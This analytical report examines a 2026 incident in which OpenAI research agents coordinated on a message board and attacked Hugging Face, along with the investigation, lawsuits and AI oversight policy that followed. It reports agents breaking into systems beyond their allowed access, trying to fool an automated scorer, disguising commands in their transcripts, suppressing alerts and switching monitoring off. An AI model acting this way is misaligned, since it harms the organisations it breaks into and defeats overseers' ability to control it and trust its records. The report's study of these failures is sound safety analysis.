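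OpenAI admits that, during those days, the message board's existence and the significance of agents communicating "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had identified the board eight days before the takeover came to light. This is the clearest case of structural secrecy in the timeline, even if everyone involved acted innocently. If the leaders had known, they might have asked what the agents would try next, as well as whether the old hole was closed.

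Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July another alert showed suspicious activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, contacted Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made the connection largely because its agents had attacked OpenAI too. Hugging Face might have made it eventually, because its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

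Fifty-five days passed between 26 May and 20 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That is probably right, but OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts the on-call staff handled in that time, or how many were false alarms.

### Would the new rules have worked?

OpenAI says the monitoring it now has would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system reads the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Before the attack, OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly on agents that help its staff write code, and much less on research like the ExploitGym runs. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company has admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The lack of monitoring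 may therefore have been an organisational failure itself, if someone had asked for it and not got it.

OpenAI's estimate also comes from applying the monitor to a case the company had already studied in detail, and it assumes that the agents would not have interfered with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

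An earlier alert would not have been enough either. When the alert arrived on 27 June, the responders understood much of what it meant, but the run continued. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a better answer to that problem. The alarm was genuine, so nobody could have shown it to be false, and under the rule staff would have been expected to pause if somebody had classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, to clarify who can pause or end the work, and to specify which teams must take part. An obvious test of these changes would be to give the 27 June alert to staff who don't know the story and see what they do.

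### Six days on site

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work over six days at the company's offices. The visit was originally planned for two days, but the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data.

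In July METR had set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators got some of it:

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the model that led the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either |
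| Read complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most agents that used the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the planned remedies deal with the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the answers online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company can guard against stolen answers by hiding them better, but if agents are trying to deceive whoever checks their work, it also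 has to worry about whether it can trust its records.

The records were a problem because in at least 96 of the transcripts an agent had made one command look like another. The investigators found only small alterations, which were tests aimed at the scorer and not at people, but they could not rule out having missed larger ones.

They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, because there were well over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. There is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol covered anything up. Even so, a model from a different developer would have been more independent, because two models from the same company are more likely to share blind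 spots.

An investigation can depend heavily on what the company hands over. OpenAI initially selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators got the larger set, which came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, only on their last visit. They say that each return visit deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report considerably. If they had stopped after two days, as planned, they would have published a less complete account and might not have known what was missing.

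OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, though the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. Their private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to thirty. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Even honest evaluators have a reason to be tactful when they depend on developers for access. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

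The agreement excluded OpenAI's response from the investigation, which is the biggest gap for understanding how the organisation behaved. The investigators did not check who saw the warnings or why the run continued on 27 June, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The timeline of warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's account. The embarrassing parts are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a decision to ignore an alarm. It is harder to know whether OpenAI left out other alarms.

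Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Unlike Haddon-Cave in his report on the Nimrod, OpenAI did not name the people who made the decisions. Leaving out names can encourage staff to be candid, but OpenAI could still have explained what those people knew and what rule they thought they were following.

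### The same trouble elsewhere

OpenAI was not the only developer whose agents escaped. In May 2026 METR published a review of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four companies contributed information and their most capable models. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. That same month, a team at OpenAI noticed agents getting online. OpenAI later attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may well have been rare, but several of its parts had already been described in published work.

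On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some of the break-ins dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. The dates suggest that Anthropic found some of this by searching its records after OpenAI's statement. If so, one company's disclosure can help uncover another's incidents, and Anthropic's usual monitoring had missed a break-in for up to three months. According to NPR, Meta has since reported that its systems also hacked into places they should not have.

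When several companies have the same kind of incident within a few months, it may be a common-cause failure, and the simplest cause would be a shared supplier. The security company Irregular, for example, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and one wrong setting in a contractor's test environment could let several developers' agents reach real targets. But a contractor's mistake would not explain the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own research environment and went through a service OpenAI ran itself. To tell whether one would explain the other incidents, we would need to know who set up each test and whether the same error recurred.

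Shared methods are a more likely common cause. Frontier developers all use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating. OpenAI says that every current frontier model has a habit of finding unintended ways to earn a reward. Developers also switch off some safeguards to measure a model's capabilities, and many tests contain tasks that nobody can solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

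If the methods are to blame, replacing a contractor would achieve little, and two developers would not be independent safeguards against each other's errors. For example, a plan might rely on a second company's model to monitor the first company's agents. If both models learned from similar rewards to get round restrictions, the monitor may fail to detect tricks it would use itself.

### California's complaint

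On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, which the state calls an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

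Its most striking claim is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general's press statement described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The two counts may not cover the same events, since an agent could get out of its test environment without attacking anybody.

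The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control. If OpenAI counted episodes, the Hugging Face attack counted as one, even though about 700 agents took part. We also don't know how many tests there were, and July's ExploitGym runs alone launched tens of thousands of agents. A company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so OpenAI's figure would be weak evidence of whether it is worse than its rivals, even if they had published theirs.

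The complaint also lists other victims, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Such victims need to be told quickly, because an agency can't warn patients or change its passwords until it knows about a break-in. In its August plan, OpenAI promised to settle who decides when to notify the people affected, which suggests this was unclear when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

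California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, discouraged staff from speaking up about safety, and obstructed the investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A spokesman for OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. His complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it is hardly reassuring, since it implies that the whole industry has the problem.

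No court has yet tested the allegations, and OpenAI's timeline supports some of them better than others. The state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents, and the company has largely conceded that it missed some. The claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is more doubtful. OpenAI later found that on 26 May agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. Anyone who knew this at the time could have foreseen something worse, but it isn't clear that anyone knew.

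There is a small dispute about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's own account, its staff found the credentials first and then contacted Hugging Face.

California blames an internal culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI's report contains almost nothing that could confirm or refute this, because it describes what staff did but rarely why. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain emails and testimony that explain their decisions. Outsiders might then learn whether anyone mentioned a deadline when cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

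The lawsuit may also make future incident reports less informative. NPR notes that the state drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that short reports are safest. AI developers have no arrangement like aviation's, which offers some protection in return for telling an independent investigator everything.

### Three dismissals and two resignations

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They then published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). They feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

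Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. He had also repeatedly raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning, according to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve that ability. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's short-term interests.

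OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that the company forgives mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes them as saying that the breach went beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what the breach was.

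Each side may be partly right. A researcher can break a rule about confidential information while trying to make models safer, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI's reluctance to discuss the matter doesn't show which side is right, because employers often keep such matters private. To settle the dispute, someone independent would have to find out what the researchers shared, whether their managers had approved it, and how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material for commercial reasons.

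Whoever is right, colleagues may become more guarded with outside evaluators. Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer at OpenAI about a gap she knows of in a monitor. She has read that a colleague lost his job over the way he talked to METR, but she doesn't know exactly what he did wrong. Her safest answer is that she has to check with someone. METR's investigators found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming in the summer, but the next team may find them less open. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by publishing examples of what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first.

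That same month David Robinson, who had spent about three and a half years at OpenAI, published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He was criticising a system he had helped build, which makes him more believable than someone with only a grudge against it.

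Robinson thinks that new rules won't be enough, because the problem is how people work. Financial Express quotes him as calling incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson argues that this suits ordinary software but not systems whose failures could be irreversible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he would have liked to stay and argue for change, but the company was moving too fast for that.

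His diagnosis doesn't quite fit the Hugging Face attack, because the model that led it was never meant for release. But between 5 and 7 July the responders did what he describes, fixing each problem as it came up. The press reports of his essay contain few checkable details, such as a launch at which managers cut testing short. An account like his is better evidence of what working there felt like to an experienced employee than of how often the organisation's procedures failed.

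Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so leaving seems to have cost him a lot of money. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic follows its own rules, because someone could believe both that a technology is terribly dangerous and that his employer handles it more carefully than anyone else. Anthropic itself later put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

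### Asking the people who stay

Public resignations are a poor guide to how many employees share a concern. Imagine two companies with 1,000 employees each. At the first, 30 people think the safety process is failing, and 10 of them resign and say why. At the second, 500 people think so, but most would lose shares by leaving or believe they can do more good by staying, and again only 10 resign and say why. Outsiders see ten critics in each case and can't tell whether the staff who stay silent are content, afraid or busy.

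OpenAI told Robinson that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. It has done both, and it has published more about its failures than it had to. This counts against the idea that its leaders never listen. But leaders can't pause work over a warning that hasn't reached them, which is the problem the Hugging Face timeline exposed.

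An anonymous staff survey could help reveal incidents that employees see but don't report outside their team. Frontier developers may well have such surveys already, as Boeing did before a congressional committee obtained its survey. Answers to general questions about safety culture predict accidents only weakly, so a developer would do better to ask about particular events. For instance, it could ask whether employees had, in the past three months, seen an agent do something it wasn't allowed to do, whether they had told anyone outside their team, and what had happened next.

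If OpenAI had put those questions to its researchers in early June 2026, it might have heard from the team that had noticed agents getting online. An outside evaluator would be the best person to collect the answers and publish the totals, because staff who fear for their jobs may not believe their employer's promise of anonymity. People in a team of five or six may not be candid even with an outside evaluator.

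## How public oversight of AI has performed

People who write safety plans usually expect governments to make rules in time, enforce them, check companies' claims independently, and listen when someone inside a company raises an alarm. By early December 2026, governments had made some progress on all four. But the public bodies that knew most about frontier models couldn't compel developers to do anything, and the European Commission, which had the power to compel them, had so far only asked questions.

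### The rules that came late

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Makers of high-risk systems built into regulated products, who already had an extra year, got until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

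The Commission's main argument for the delay was that preparations were unfinished. European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards companies would use to comply, and some countries had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to cut costs for European firms. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

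The claim about readiness holds up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still inviting comments on a draft form for assessing how a high-risk system affects people's rights. Under the original timetable, organisations would have needed that form in August. But the same argument could justify another delay in 2027, and some of the companies that would benefit help write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that just over half the members of the main standards committee came from companies or consultancies. This doesn't show that those members stalled the work, and a committee without engineers would write poor standards.

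The postponement also matters less for severe harm than for hiring or lending. Frontier developers fall mainly under the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models, which applied from 2 August 2025 as planned. The code of practice that explains how to comply with them came out that July, about two months late. Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, so lawmakers can move quickly when they agree.

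### Four months of questions from Brussels

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to test general-purpose AI models, demand documents from the companies that make them, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The later steps concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents:

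| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late August | Questions to developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring |
| Late August | Questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data |
| October | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
| November | More questions to both, on the number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes to safety practice, and reports that new models are harder to monitor |
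| Early December | No formal proceedings yet, and no fine |

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the European Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November. Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests.

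It is hard to say whether the Commission has been slow. It asked about the Hugging Face attack more than two months after OpenAI had admitted its part in it, and California sued OpenAI before the Commission opened a case. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an official had promised "constructive dialogue" with developers. In the same article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that wanted early action, warned that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But a fine has to survive in court, and four months isn't long to build a case against a company with excellent lawyers.

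It is also legally unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack. But under Article 55, companies that make the riskiest models must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. If the exemption applied, the EU would have little power over a model until its developer decided to sell it.

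The EU's AI Office is small. The Commission put its staff at a little over 125 in 2025, and many of them worked on other things, such as encouraging European industry to use AI. OpenAI alone employs thousands. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. The AI Office can't come close to that by itself. An independent scientific panel can formally warn it about a dangerous model, and Mätzler notes that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Still, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others support an open letter, described by Uuk, complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asking the EU to build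 the capacity to verify them.

Pressure from Washington could also discourage enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes punish an American company anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether it has become more cautious since.

### Government testers who need an invitation

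Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 and many capable researchers, but no legal right to examine a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet done so.

Access later improved, and in late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. These tests have given the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had got round the safeguards of every system it had tested. But it also reported that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting one model to help with biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six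 months later. Readers have more reason to believe in this progress than if a developer had reported it about its own models.

The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also depends on agreements with developers. In September 2025 it published a harsh evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the model. It may find it harder to publish an equally harsh evaluation of a company whose cooperation it needs for the next test.

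In June 2026 Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but it too is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). One argument for voluntary access is that companies may tell more to a tester that can't punish them, much as pilots admit more to NASA than to the FAA. But the FAA still regulates those pilots, while a developer that turns down a government tester usually faces no other oversight.

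In Britain, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. The country's AI Security Institute still has no power to compel access to those companies' models. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). He hopes to get a global agreement ratified at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

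### Who may report a danger, and to whom

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, contains the first American rules specifically for warnings about frontier AI. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. It is debatable whether agents that disguised their commands during a hacking test qualify. A developer could easily conclude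 that it doesn't have to report a near miss, the kind of event from which airlines learned most.

The protection for whistleblowers is narrow too. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on more general laws. It protects what employees tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority to deal with the problem, but not what they tell outside evaluators. If Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI disputes, this provision might not help him. Mikita Balesni, dismissed at the same time, wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the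 spotlight* (2026). Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which might have helped with the warnings that OpenAI's leaders never heard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It has no whistleblower section, but the state's general law already protects employees, former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would provide similar protection nationwide. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. Bills that haven't passed by early January lapse, and their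 sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

Some states have also begun to regulate AI audits. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois now requires developers to have safety audits, and that California enacted laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. California's process could stop a company from calling any friendly consultant an auditor, but both states' laws are too new for anyone to know whether the audits will be honest.

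The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with sales of $20 billion a year earns in less than half an hour. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more.

### Who polices the self-policed

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories took on no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

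The companies have since agreed to some deadlines, which the voluntary commitments of 2023 mostly lacked. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not be able to check what the auditor sees.

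The Accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), asks the auditor to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a company intends to monitor only the agents that help its staff write code, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended while research agents run unwatched, as they mostly did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, which might close this gap, but they would be setting the standards for themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

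A Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is following up. Clayton said after its first meeting that it had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure that companies implement the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should regulate. Trump also set it up to keep America ahead in AI, which gives it a conflict between promotion and safety similar to the one Fukushima's regulator had.

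*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. He based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

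| | White House Accord | Planned standards body | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor hired by each company | Probably auditors certified by the body | FINRA's own examiners |
| Who pays | Not stated | Not announced | Member firms, through fees |
| What follows a breach | Nothing specified | Not announced | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Who stands behind it | Nobody with legal power over a breach | No government body, as planned | The Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules |

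FINRA can discipline a broker because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. Even so, both FINRA and the government regulator examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. An AI body without government backing would be weaker, because a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. Stan reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

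A body without government backing would also face antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can be breaking the law, so a purely private body might find it hardest to do what Hassabis most wanted from it.

The Accord lets companies choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system did, although Gujarat's regulator could at least strike off an auditor who lied. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, says outside testers can't change how companies behave without other measures, such as requiring companies to fix what the testers find. The Accord leaves that to the company's own board.

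### Has the industry captured its regulators?

Many critics blame capture for this. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, such as steering debate towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the influence of industry on academics, and nine the control of information. These are useful things to look for, but the study collected experts' opinions about how capture happens, so it can't show how often it does.

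Lobbying records show that AI companies are trying to influence policy. MIT Technology Review found that OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. This spending doesn't prove influence, and Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture also requires evidence that the industry moved policy away from the public interest.

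The EU's delay only partly fits the pattern of capture. Companies asked for it and got most of what they wanted, but the missing standards were a real problem, and enforcing rules that nobody knew how to follow might not have served the public either. The history of the AI Act also counts against capture. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, according to documents obtained by TIME. The final Act didn't treat them that way, but lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's first draft.

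New York is a better example. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed to sign it only with changes, which cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. This moved the policy towards what the industry wanted. But Hochul also wanted to match California's law, and Trump had just told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This looks like weak capture at most, because the law still does some good.

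Federal policy fits the charge of industry capture least well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws that several of the largest technology companies had wanted. A year later the leading developers asked for federal oversight of their standards body and didn't get it. They may have hoped oversight would keep out new competitors, as Stigler's theory of regulation would suggest, but a captured government would have agreed to the request. The industry is also divided. Investors in AI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

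Honest disagreement explains some of the federal inaction. Rubio-Licht writes that the Trump administration doesn't believe AI poses the risks the industry itself warns about, and that it worries about losing to China. These views could be badly mistaken even if nobody paid the administration to hold them.

A shortage of expertise could explain much of the rest. The AI Office needs people who understand how developers train models, and developers pay those people far more than a government can. Outside evaluators who work among a company's staff may come to see things as their colleagues do. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls placing auditors there "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This can happen without anyone intending it, so it wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but a regulator could end up just as lenient.

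These explanations call for different remedies, and we can find out which one applies. If the AI Office mainly lacks expertise, we would expect it to become tougher as it hires more specialists. If companies are steering it, its decisions would probably follow their requests even when its own experts advise otherwise. To check this, outsiders would need to see the experts' advice and records of who met the officials and what they asked for.

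## How to stress-test a safety plan against organisational failure

Inquiries, lawsuits and leaks can show how a plan failed, but only after people have relied on it. An organisational stress test can reveal weak points earlier. Planners and safety engineers in other fields have developed five methods that suit AI safety plans. Some need only a few people who know the organisation well and have time to think, while others take up executives' time or interrupt real work.

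### List what has to be true

RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. It has five steps:

1. List every assumption behind the plan, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Mark the ones that could plausibly fail while the plan is in use, and whose failure would force a big change to it.
3. For each marked assumption, choose a signpost, which is an early sign that the assumption is starting to fail.
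4. Decide what to do now to make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Prepare something that would still help if it failed.

Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Reviewers can look for them by searching the plan for the word "will" and asking each time who will act and why they would still want to when the time comes. For example, "We will pause training" might turn out to mean that the chief executive will give up several months' lead on the advice of a team she has met twice.

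Google published a plan for making very capable AI safe in April 2025. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) lists eight conditions he thinks the plan depends on. For example, capabilities have to improve without unexpectedly large jumps, and Google needs enough time to work out safeguards after it sees a new capability. Somebody also has to judge correctly which level of capability is dangerous, and the tests have to detect any dangerous abilities.

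The other four conditions arise because Google plans to use AI to help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The AI helper has to be aligned itself, or easy to catch if it isn't, or safe to use anyway. An AI capable enough to solve alignment must not already be a threat to humanity. An AI short of superintelligence has to be able to solve alignment. Google will also have to spend enough of its computing power on alignment instead of on something more profitable.

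Only the last of these is explicitly an assumption about an institution, but others include one implicitly. Having enough time to work out safeguards depends partly on whether Google would postpone a launch, and detecting a danger through tests depends partly on how many weeks the testers get.

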